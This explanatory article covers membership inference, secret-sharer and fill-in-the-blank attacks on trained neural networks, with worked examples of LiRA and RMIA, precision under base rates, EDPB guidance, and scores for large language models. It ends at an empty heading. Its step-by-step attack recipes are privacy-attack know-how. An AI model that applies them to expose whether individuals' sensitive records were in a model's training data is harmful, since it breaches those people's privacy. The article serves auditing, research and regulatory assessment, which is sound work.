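# Membership inference, secret-sharer and fill-in-the-blank attacks on trained neural networks

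## What the three kinds of attack ask of a trained model

A trained neural network can reveal information about individual examples in its training data. Researchers test for this leakage with three families of attack. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a given record was in its training set. Secret-sharer tests plant random secrets in the training data and measure how much the trained model reveals about them. Fill-in-the-blank attacks hide part of a record and check whether the model supplies the missing part. These methods are useful to attackers, to companies checking their own products before release, and to people who suspect that a developer used their recordings without asking. The model under attack or audit is the target model. Records in its training set are members, and all others are non-members.

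### Training, loss and log-perplexity

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The developer runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the right answers. A training program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and moves on to the next one. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) put the usual batch at 32 to 1,024 examples and add that developers often need several passes over the whole training set, called epochs, to reach the best accuracy. Each record therefore influences the weights several times, always towards a lower loss on that record. As a result, a model may behave differently on its training data, with the loss on a member tending to end up somewhat below the loss on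 a comparable non-member.

For models that produce sequences, such as text or the transcript of a recording, the loss takes a convenient form. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After "Mary had a little", a decent model of English gives "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one. Log-perplexity adds up the surprise over the whole sequence:

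log-perplexity(x₁ … xₙ) = −log₂ Pr(x₁ … xₙ) = Σᵢ −log₂ Pr(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A token with probability 1/2 contributes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 contributes ten. A lower total means the sequence is more expected. In a speech recogniser, the probabilities also depend on the audio, so the sum measures how expected a transcript is given the recording.

A record's score alone reveals little about whether the record was in the training set, because some sequences are easy to predict anyway. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent English model should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training set. An attack therefore has to compare a record's score with the scores of similar material from outside the training set, and much of the skill is in choosing that material.

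### Memorization and generalization

Suppose a speech recogniser correctly transcribes one of its own training recordings, in which a woman in a quiet room reads out "the meeting starts at nine". This is not evidence of leakage, because a good recogniser would get that sentence right from any clear speaker, even if it had never been trained on this recording. Doing well on new data is called generalization, and it is the purpose of training. Suppose instead that the recording contains a rare surname, drowned out by a passing lorry, and the recogniser writes the surname anyway. If nothing else in the sentence or the training data points to that name, it most likely came from this recording's own transcript, which is called memorization.

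Comparing a model trained with the record to one trained without it defines the difference exactly. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the European Union's data protection authorities, uses the same test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). The draft compares a dataset D that includes a person named John Smith with a copy D′ that has none of his data. If an inference about Smith works equally well from what D and D′ produce, it rests on the population at large and not on his data. Retraining a large model for every record takes far too much computation, so practical attacks use less demanding methods to approximate the model trained without the record.

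Memorization is also distinct from overtraining, which means training for so long that the loss on held-out data begins to rise. Carlini and colleagues found that their networks memorized rare, random sequences early in training, well before that point, so a held-out loss that is still falling does not rule out memorization. Overtraining does matter for membership inference, though, because a wide gap between training and test performance makes members easy to spot. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) reviewed 61 published pairings of an attack with a dataset, all on classifiers. Only 37 gave enough information to check for overfitting, and in 27 of those the target's training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Many published success rates therefore come from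 models that leak more than a well-trained product would.

### What the tester must already hold

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training set, and the tester must already have the full record. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker comparing the model's confidence on that record with its confidence on records from outside the training set. The evidence is statistical, and the tester, who already knows the record's contents, learns only about its membership. Membership can be harmless or very sensitive depending on the dataset. If the training data came from a hospital, for example, membership reveals that the person was a patient.

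To run a secret-sharer test, the tester must be able to add training data, which most outsiders can't do. The tester inserts a random sequence, called a canary, such as "The random number is 281265017". After training, the tester compares the canary's log-perplexity with that of all the other numbers that could have been used instead. A measure called exposure expresses the canary's rank among them in bits. Since the digits are random, general skill with language can't explain a low log-perplexity, so the test avoids the difficulty with the quiet-room recording. Because the canary is artificial, the developer can use the result to estimate how a real secret of similar form and frequency would probably fare under the same training, but not as direct evidence about any real person's data.

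Fill-in-the-blank attacks start from a record with a part missing, such as a letter without the name, an image with a region cut out, or a recording in which noise replaces a word (noise masking). They test whether the model restores the missing part. A correct answer is a piece of the record itself, so this kind of attack comes closest to what most people would call a leak. But a correct answer is easily mistaken for evidence of memorization. Completing "Merry" with "Christmas" shows nothing about whether the model memorized a particular record, and a model that fills a masked first name with "John" will sometimes be right by luck.

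### Levels of access

What a tester can compute depends on how much of the model they can access. A tester who sees only the final output (a label, a generated text or a transcript) can run a fill-in-the-blank attack and a crude form of membership inference that counts transcription errors. Computing log-perplexity requires the probabilities behind the output. Carlini and colleagues assumed this second level of access throughout, with an attacker who can send a great many queries and adapt them along the way, but who sees only the probabilities. A tester with the weights can compute all of this without query limits, and can also inspect the network's internal values and the direction in which training on a record would change the weights.

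How well a defence works also depends on the attacker's access. A filter that blocks names in the output protects against people who use the product, but not against someone who has the weights and can run the model without it. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), measures on outputs may reduce the chance of obtaining personal data through queries but not through direct extraction, and an assessment should consider both. It also says that a publicly available model may need tougher testing than one that only employees can reach. If an attack fails at one level of access, that is poor evidence that attacks with more access would fail.

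### One recording or one speaker

Membership inference can test for a single recording or for a person. If a speaker contributed 300 recordings, the record-level question is whether one particular recording was in the training set. The speaker-level question (user-level, for text) is whether any of that speaker's recordings were. A tester might try to answer it with new recordings of the same voice, without having any of the training files.

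Testing for a single recording and testing for a speaker can give different results. A tester who pools hundreds of recordings may detect a trace that is too faint to find in one. Comparing models trained with and without one recording reveals little about the speaker if 299 others stay in both training sets. "Record" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it usually means one example, but the EDPB's draft guidelines use it for all the data known to relate to one individual, which in a collection of face photographs could be every picture of the same person. A developer who reports that no single recording is detectable has therefore not necessarily answered the question a regulator would ask.

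### Measuring success, and the base rate

A membership attack scores each candidate record, and the tester flags every record that scores above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. The area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate (AUC) summarizes the attack's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

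AUC can hide the cases that matter most. An attack that identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has an AUC of 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, even though it fully exposes that 1%. Jebreel and colleagues describe a recent consensus among researchers to report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, instead of AUC.

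Neither rate answers the question a person holding a flagged record would ask, namely how likely it is that this record really is a member. That is precision, and it depends on the share p of candidates who are members to begin with:

precision = (p × true positive rate) / (p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

Suppose an attack catches 80% of members at a 10% false positive rate, and the tester runs it on 1,000 candidates.

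| Members among 1,000 candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |

The attack is the same in every row. When half the candidates are members, a flag is good evidence of membership. When only one in a hundred is a member, more than nine flags in ten are wrong, because there are so many non-members that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the members flagged correctly. To bring the share of correct flags in the last row back to 89%, the tester would have to cut the false positive rate about a hundredfold, to 0.1%.

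In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues made an early case for measuring precision when members are scarce. But *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) found that, with rare exceptions, papers on membership attacks still tested on equal numbers of members and non-members. Jebreel and colleagues recalculated the published results for a pool in which one candidate in ten is a member. One early attack on an image classifier fell from 97% precision to 78%, and only 16 of the 61 pairings could be shown to stay at 95% or above. The base rate p varies from case to case. It is tiny for someone who scans the general population for patients of one clinic, but may be high for a hospital that tests a supplier's model against its own archive.

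The reported false positive rate can be lower than a real attacker would get. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) examined LiRA, one of the strongest membership attacks. LiRA produced no false positives when its threshold was tuned on the target model. A real attacker can only set the threshold from reference models, which are trained on known data for this purpose. With that threshold, LiRA did produce false positives, and their rate varied.

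### Why the answer matters

The privacy risk is clearest when membership itself is the secret, as with a model trained on the records of HIV or cancer patients. Jebreel and colleagues accept that such cases exist but think the general danger is overstated. They argue that if the training data cover only part of a population, another person may share the details known to the attacker, so the target can plausibly deny being in the data. If the data cover everybody, learning that someone is a member reveals nothing new. This argument is strong for tables of ages and postcodes but seems weaker for a voice recording, which belongs to one person and is unlikely to have a double. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, object that research on language models focuses too much on memorization and neglects harms such as inferring private facts from innocuous text.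 Their objection concerns research priorities and does not undermine the measurements themselves.

In an audit of data use, the tester is instead an author, broadcaster or speaker who wants to show that a developer trained on their material, so a false positive becomes a false accusation. The 2026 study of LiRA similarly concludes that low precision weakens an individual membership claim as evidence, even when the claim would justify a closer look.

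Under European law, the results can affect whether a model counts as personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation does not cover anonymous information, so a developer has much to gain from showing that a model is anonymous. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries must both be insignificant for every person in the training data, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Some models fail this test by design, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice. For other models, the opinion lists membership inference among the attacks that a developer's tests could include, but cautions that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to that attack. KC and colleagues go further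 and argue that memorization is a form of processing that already needs a legal justification, whether or not anyone extracts the data.

The EDPB's draft guidelines of 2026, which were open for comment until 30 October, set out a legal test similar to precision. They treat membership inference as one way in which supposedly anonymous data can turn out not to be anonymous, and give the example of a rowing club's dataset that reveals that a man named Alex is a member. An inference doesn't have to be certain to count. It has to be reliable enough for someone to single a person out and treat them differently, and success against one individual is enough. But in another example, an attacker infers the salaries of a whole workforce, gets one right, and can't tell which. The board considers that technique too ineffective to count.

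## Membership inference with reference models, step by step

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who trains the target model, and an attacker. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, gave the game a formal definition, and later papers use close variants. A round goes like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains the target model on it.
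2. The challenger flips a fair coin and, depending on how it falls, picks either a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, can query the target model, and can draw other records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses whether the record was a member.

Over many rounds, the share of correct guesses is the attack's balanced accuracy, which is 50% for blind guessing. Yeom and colleagues instead report the advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so a balanced accuracy of 60% equals an advantage of 20 percentage points. Members and non-members come from the same population, so the attacker can't tell them apart from the record alone, and any advantage has to come from the model. The experiment uses a fair coin for convenience, but members are usually much rarer than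 non-members in practice.

### One threshold for every record

The simplest attack in Yeom and colleagues uses only the target model. For a classifier, the loss on a record is −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class (its confidence). The attacker computes this loss and guesses "member" if it is below a fixed threshold. Yeom and colleagues proved that the attacker's advantage grows with the gap between training and test error, so overfitting is enough to make the attack work. They also showed that overfitting isn't necessary for leakage in general, by building a malicious training procedure whose models generalize almost as well as normal ones but reveal exactly which records were in the training set.

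The loss threshold does reasonably well on average but poorly at identifying members with confidence. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a network trained on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Its balanced accuracy was 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be surest of membership, the guess was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest losses, the guess of non-membership was always right. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 0% of members.

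Almost any decent classifier has a low loss on an easy image, such as a clear photograph of an aeroplane against a blue sky, so a low loss on such an image is only weak evidence that it was in the training set. A high loss is good evidence that an image was not in the training set, because training would probably have reduced it.

### Learning from models with known training data

A year before the loss-threshold attack, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) proposed a more elaborate attack that introduced reference models, which it called shadow models. The attacker trains 10 to 100 shadow models to imitate the target, using data whose membership the attacker controls. The attacker then queries each shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of other records, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". On these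 labelled outputs, the attacker trains a separate attack classifier for each class. Finally, the attacker feeds the target model's output on the disputed record to the attack classifier for that record's class, which predicts whether the record was in the target's training data.

The attacker needs data that resemble the target's training set. Besides fresh records from the same population, Shokri and colleagues tried records generated from population statistics, real records corrupted with noise, and artificial inputs found by searching for ones that the target classified with high confidence. The search needs no outside data, but they warned that it may fail on high-resolution images, where there are too many possible inputs to search. They also attacked models on Google's and Amazon's cloud services. They didn't know which algorithms the services used, so they had the same service train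 the reference models.

The results drew attention to membership inference. When half the candidates were members, the attack's median precision was 71% to 78% on CIFAR-10, depending on the size of the training set, and 97% to 100% on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. On shopping records, it was 94% against a Google model and 74% against an Amazon one. However, the target models were badly overfitted. Those with the largest training sets classified only 60% of new images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100.

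Unlike a fixed loss threshold, the attack classifier can use the full list of class probabilities, and it learns from examples what separates members from non-members in each class. But it applies the same rule to every record in a class, so it still mistakes easy non-member images for members. When Carlini and colleagues reran the attack on better-trained CIFAR-10 models, it identified 0.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

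### Giving each record its own comparison

To see how much records differ, Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and recorded each model's loss on individual images. The images differed both in how high the loss was for models that had never trained on them and in how low it got for models that had. Some unusual images went from a high loss to a low one when they were included in training, while some ordinary images still had a fairly high loss. No single loss threshold therefore works for all images.

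Sablayrolles and colleagues had already acted on this in 2019 by setting a separate threshold for each record, about halfway between the average loss of reference models trained with it and the average loss of those trained without it. The method looked slightly worse than the plain loss threshold on average-case metrics, but in Carlini and colleagues' comparison it beat most other attacks at low false positive rates. Because it uses only the averages, a loss beyond the halfway point is weak evidence of membership when the record's loss varies widely from one model to the next.

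The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, takes the spread into account as well. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of the population, half of them with the record in question (IN models) and half without it (OUT models). If each training set is a random half of one large pool, every record in the pool is in about half the sets, and the same models can serve to test all of them.
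2. Query each reference model on the record and rescale its confidence p in the correct class as φ = log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal distribution to the IN scores and another to the OUT scores, which means estimating two means and two variances.
4. Query the target model on the record, rescale its confidence in the same way, and divide the height of the IN curve at that score by the height of the OUT curve. This is the likelihood ratio.
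5. Flag the record as a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold chosen for the false positive rate the tester will tolerate.

The attack rescales confidences because the raw values crowd together near 0 and 1. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same, but their rescaled values are 4.6 and 6.9. Carlini and colleagues found that only the rescaled values came close to a normal distribution. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test based on the same score has a higher true positive rate than the likelihood ratio test at a given false positive rate, provided the two distributions are correct.

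Suppose that a record's rescaled scores centre on 2 for models trained without it and on 4 for models trained with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The target model's score is 4.5. The ratio is then

exp(−(4.5 − 4)²/2) / exp(−(4.5 − 2)²/2) = exp(−0.125 + 3.125) = e³ ≈ 20

A score of 4.5 is thus about 20 times as likely if the record was a member. The probability of membership is then 95% if half the candidates are members, but 17% if only one in a hundred is. For an easy record whose scores centre on 4.4 when the model wasn't trained on it and 4.6 when it was, the same score gives a ratio of exactly 1, which is no evidence either way. An attacker using a loss threshold would treat the two records alike.

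A strict threshold can miss most members. To hold the false positive rate for the first record at 0.1%, the tester can flag only scores above 5.09, where the ratio is about 65. The observed score of 4.5 would not be flagged. The record would score above 5.09 in only 14% of models trained on it, even though its AUC is 0.92.

### What LiRA costs and what it achieved

The full version of the attack, online LiRA, takes a lot of computation because the tester has to train new IN models for each new record. Carlini and colleagues therefore also proposed offline LiRA, which uses only OUT models trained in advance. The tester computes the probability that a non-member would score at least as high as the target did, which is 0.6% in the example above.

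Both versions depend heavily on the normal curve. A tester who only counts how many reference scores exceed the target's can't measure a false positive rate below one divided by the number of reference models, which is about 0.4% with 256 models. A fitted curve extends further into the tail, but at rates such as 0.001% the tester relies on its shape where there are hardly any data.

The comparison in Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models for each dataset:

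| Attack | CIFAR-10: members caught at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100: members caught at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Attack classifier (Shokri) | 0.3% | 59.6% | 1.6% | 74.5% |
| Threshold per record (Sablayrolles) | 1.7% | 56.3% | 7.4% | 69.1% |
| Online LiRA | 8.4% | 63.8% | 27.6% | 82.6% |

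LiRA is modestly better than the loss threshold by balanced accuracy, but far better at a low false positive rate. AUC is also uninformative here. Versions of LiRA with different rescalings all had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.72 on CIFAR-10, although their true positive rates at low false positive rates differed by orders of magnitude. On a small language model, LiRA identified only 1.4% of members.

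Carlini and colleagues added LiRA's parts to the loss-threshold attack one at a time. Using a separate threshold for each record raised the true positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 1.7%. Rescaling then raised it to 1.9%, and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. Finally, querying the target on 18 mirrored and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%, because the model had trained on such copies too.

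The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the target was built and trained. Reference models with a somewhat different architecture did nearly as well, and the choice of optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) hardly mattered. A wrong guess about how the developer had distorted the training images weakened the attack most. The attack worked equally well when the reference models' data had no overlap with the target's training set, but it caught fewer members when that data came from a different source.

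### RMIA, a test for attackers with few reference models

LiRA deteriorates quickly with fewer than 64 reference models, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate a mean and a variance. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), which is designed for that situation. RMIA uses reference models too, but it also compares the record with many other records from the population.

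For a record x, the tester divides the target model's confidence on x by the average confidence of the reference models on x. This ratio corrects for easy records, since an aeroplane against a blue sky gets a high value in both places. The tester then computes the same ratio for a random record z from the population and checks whether x has the higher one:

[Pr(x | target) / Pr(x)] ÷ [Pr(z | target) / Pr(z)] ≥ γ

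Here Pr(x) and Pr(z) are the reference averages, and γ is a margin of at least 1. RMIA's score for x is the share of random records z for which this condition holds.

Suppose the target's confidence on x is 0.9 and the reference average is 0.6, a ratio of 1.5. For a random record z, they are 0.8 and 0.7, a ratio of 1.14, so x beats z with γ set to 1. If x beats 97% of the random records, its score is 0.97. With γ at 1, a threshold of 0.97 should wrongly flag about 3% of non-members, so the score translates directly into an error rate. The comparison also gives the tester a scale for judging the ratio, which LiRA lacks. A ratio of 1.5 is striking if most records are near 1, but unremarkable if the target is more confident than the reference models about everything. About 2,500 random records were enough in the experiments, and using them required only queries.

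Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured both attacks on CIFAR-10. Each cell below contains the AUC and then the share of members caught at a false positive rate of 0.01%:

| Reference models | Offline LiRA | Online LiRA | RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53; 0.5% | – | 0.69; 1.2% (offline) |
| 4 | 0.55; 1.0% | 0.67; 1.4% | 0.71; 2.9% (offline) |
| 127 | 0.55; 1.4% | – | 0.72; 4.2% (offline) |
| 254 | – | 0.72; 3.4% | 0.72; 4.3% (online) |

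With a single reference model, offline LiRA is barely better than guessing, while RMIA comes close to its best AUC. With 254 models, the two attacks have the same AUC, and studies disagree about which is better. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that RMIA did better at very low false positive rates on all three image datasets they tested with that many models, and that it identified up to 50% more members than LiRA when no false positives were allowed. However, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* cites a 2025 comparison by Pollock and colleagues in which LiRA identified substantially more vulnerable records at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

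The table also casts doubt on an earlier finding by Carlini and colleagues that offline LiRA was only slightly weaker than the online version, at 7.1% against 8.4%. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the original code and got much lower figures for the offline version, and they note that two earlier papers had shown the same discrepancy.

Later work has tried other ways to reduce computation. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Galichin and colleagues, who train reference models to copy the target's outputs so that they resemble the target more closely, although training them still takes the most computation. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) calls LiRA the primary benchmark for newer attacks.

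### The 2026 re-examination of LiRA

The success rates above come from models that were extremely confident on their training images. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* measured how much of LiRA's success remains when the developer trains more carefully and the attacker has no inside information. The experiments used 256 reference models for each setting on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of German traffic signs and a set of shopping records. Each model served once as the target, and its threshold was the median of the thresholds that would have suited the other 255.

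They compared up to three ways of training. The baseline copied the recipe of Carlini and colleagues. The regularized version used more varied image distortions, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The third version added transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and briefly adjusting it to the new task.

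On CIFAR-10 the baseline model was not badly overfitted by accuracy, which was 99.9% on training images and 93.6% on new ones, but its average loss was 71 times as high on the new images. It was nearly always right about both but far more confident about the training images, and LiRA detects that difference in confidence. Across 41 training configurations, LiRA identified more members as this loss ratio rose, and models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had given a theoretical reason to expect this by showing that LiRA's advantage grows as the gap between a model's confidence and its true accuracy widens.

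These are the results for online LiRA on CIFAR-10. The AUC and the true positive rate use a threshold tuned on the target, which favours the attacker. The precision columns use thresholds from reference models, aimed at a false positive rate of 0.001%:

| Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | AUC | Members caught at 0.1% false positives | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
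| Baseline | 93.6% | 71 | 0.76 | 10.3% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Regularized | 94.1% | 1.9 | 0.66 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Regularized, with transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.57 | 0.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

Against the baseline model, LiRA remains precise even when only one candidate in a hundred is a member, so realistic thresholds and scarce members are not enough to defeat it. They reduce its precision when combined with regularization, which pushes the IN and OUT curves so close together that a small error in the threshold misclassifies many non-members as members. The model lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 and the shopping records, regularization alone lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

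The near-perfect precision in earlier evaluations resulted partly from tuning the threshold on the target model. Each CIFAR-10 target has about 25,000 non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.001% amounts to a quarter of a record. A threshold tuned to meet that rate has to sit above every non-member, which guarantees 100% precision. When the threshold came from reference models, the false positive rate for the regularized models averaged 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466%. The rate was close to zero for most targets but very high for a few.

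This means the averages in the table make the attack look more reliable than it is. The 66.5% is the mean of the precision on each target, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. If we pool the flags from all the targets and assume that 1% of candidates are members, the reported average rates imply that only about 6% of the flags are correct. An attacker with a single target cannot tell whether it is one on which the attack performs poorly. Estimating one variance for all records, instead of one for each, made the thresholds steadier and raised precision in the same setting to 80%.

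With a looser threshold, the attacker flags more candidates, but a smaller share of them are members. At a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%, and when 1% of candidates were members, precision was 51% on the baseline, 22% with regularization, and 5% with both regularization and transfer learning.

The other datasets showed the same trend, but the size of the effect varied. On CIFAR-100, precision with 1% members fell from 95% to 70% with regularization and to 65% with transfer learning. On the shopping records, it fell from 90% to 58%. The traffic-sign model generalized well from the start, and even for the baseline, the attack identified only 0.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

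The attacker still knew the architecture and training recipe and had data from the same population, so an outsider would probably do worse. On the other hand, all the targets were small or medium-sized classifiers with plenty of data, and the authors warn that scarce or unbalanced data can bring the loss gap back. The transfer-learning figures measure only what a model reveals about the images used in the final adjustment, not about those used in its first round of training.

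### A bias from drawing every training set from one pool

Even the lower figures may be somewhat too high. In both Carlini and colleagues' work and the re-examination, each reference model's training set was a random half of one fixed pool. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that such sets overlap heavily, so the models resemble one another more than models trained on fresh data would. The scores then vary too little from model to model, and the IN and OUT curves look better separated than they are.

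When each set is half the pool, the part of the variance that comes from the choice of data shrinks by about half. If that were the only source of variation in the earlier example, a tester would measure a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1, and the AUC would appear to be 0.98 instead of 0.92. The simple correction is to divide the measured variance by 1 minus the fraction of the pool in each set. This can overcorrect, because some of the variation comes from randomness in training. A more careful version estimates the two parts separately. Jälkö and colleagues confirmed the inflation on census records and medical images, using pretrained models. It is less clear how large the inflation is for networks trained from scratch, like most of those above.

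They found a related problem with thresholds. Evaluators usually pool the scores of all records and pick one threshold that gives a false positive rate of, say, 1%. That rate is an average, and the rate for individual records can be far above or below it. In their experiments, pooling overstated how many members the attack would catch if every record had the same false positive rate.

### Ranking records by risk

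Average rates also obscure how exposed some people are. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) calculated rates separately for individual records. Jälkö and colleagues cite its finding that, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for the most vulnerable records, which a developer would have to identify before protecting them.

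Unusual records are the most likely to be detected. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 foreign images at a time to the CIFAR-10 training set and measured how far apart the IN and OUT scores were for each image. The IN and OUT scores were close together for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Correctly labelled ImageNet images were somewhat easier to detect, and images with random, mostly wrong labels were much easier, because a model is unlikely to be confident in a wrong label unless it was trained on the image with that label.

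LiRA is less reliable for listing vulnerable records when the list is made up of every record that crosses a strict threshold. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* repeated the whole procedure 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seeds. At a nominal false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 different images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. Whether a record gets flagged therefore depends heavily on chance in training. The risk in any particular deployed model is no less real, but a single audit is a poor guide to which records will be exposed after retraining.

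The order of the records was much more consistent between runs. Ranking all 50,000 images by the gap between their typical IN and OUT likelihood ratios gave similar orders in different runs, with an average correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Any two runs shared about 330 of the 500 images in the top 1%, although only 134 were in the top 1% every time. About 70% of the images that dropped out were still in the top 3%, and 90% were in the top 6%. For the same number of images common to every run, ranking also produced a shorter list than thresholding. The top 2.24% had 368 images in common across all 12 runs, out of 2,280 that appeared at least once.

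A developer can therefore use LiRA to choose which records to protect first, as long as the list errs toward including too many. Combining several runs makes it less likely that a vulnerable record is missed, but each set of 256 CIFAR-10 models took about 29 hours to train on a desktop computer, so 12 runs would take about two weeks.

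## Membership inference on large language models

A large language model is a neural network, with millions to hundreds of billions of weights, that predicts the next token of a text. Developers first pretrain it on a huge general collection of text, mostly web pages. They may then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller collection for a particular job. LiRA and RMIA work on these models in principle, but the attacker would have to pretrain the reference models too, and pretraining even one large model costs more than most research groups can afford. Most attacks on language models therefore train no reference models.

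*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that existing attacks often barely beat random guessing when members and non-members came from the same distribution. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual explanations for poor results on pretraining data: very large training sets, few passes over each text, and a blurred boundary between members and non-members. If the developer passes over the data once, each text changes the weights once, and then millions of other texts change them again, so membership leaves a fainter trace. The boundary blurs because texts overlap. Suppose that a news article is missing from the training data, but three websites that quote half of it are included. The model will probably have a low loss on the article because it learned those sentences,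 but flagging it counts as a false positive because the article itself was not in the training data.

### Scores that use only the target model

The cheapest attacks turn the target model's token probabilities into one score and flag the text if the score passes a threshold. They differ in how they correct for texts that are easy to predict anyway. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the ten tokens of an invented sentence:

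1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/32, 1/2, 1/2, 1/128, 1/4, 1/2, 1/2

The tokens carry 1, 2, 1, 5, 1, 1, 7, 2, 1 and 1 bits of surprise, so the log-perplexity is 22 bits. The loss attack of Yeom and colleagues, applied to text, divides this total by the number of tokens and makes no correction.

The zlib score divides a text's log-perplexity by its size after compression with zlib, a common compression program. A page that repeats one line fifty times has a low loss per token whether or not the model trained on it, but it also compresses to a very small size, so its zlib score is not unusually low.

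Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the K% of tokens that the model found least likely. The reasoning is that an unseen text tends to contain a few words that the model considers very unlikely, whereas training on the text would have made those words more likely too. Min-K%++ adds a correction for positions where almost any word could follow. It replaces each token's log-probability with

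z = (log₂ p − μ) / σ

Here p is the probability of the actual token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The score is the average of the lowest K% of the z values. In the example, suppose the model's prediction was spread over many tokens at the seven-bit token (μ = −6, σ = 2) but fairly concentrated at the five-bit token (μ = −2, σ = 1). Their z values are −0.5 and −3, so the five-bit token now counts as more surprising.

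In the neighbour comparison, the attacker makes several copies of a text, replacing a few words in each with plausible substitutes, and subtracts the copies' average log-perplexity from the original's. The original usually has lower perplexity even if the model wasn't trained on it, because the copies read less naturally, so only an unusually large gap is evidence of membership.

The figures in the table hold if the sentence compresses to 55 bytes (440 bits), the other eight tokens have z values above −0.5, and the altered copies average 27 bits.

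| Score | Calculation | Result | Members tend to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 22 bits ÷ 10 tokens | 2.2 | lower |
| Zlib | 22 bits ÷ 440 bits | 0.05 | lower |
| Min-20% | mean of −5 and −7 | −6 | higher |
| Min-20%++ | mean of −3 and −0.5 | −1.75 | higher |
| Neighbours | 22 bits − 27 bits | −5 | lower |

### LiRA on pretrained models

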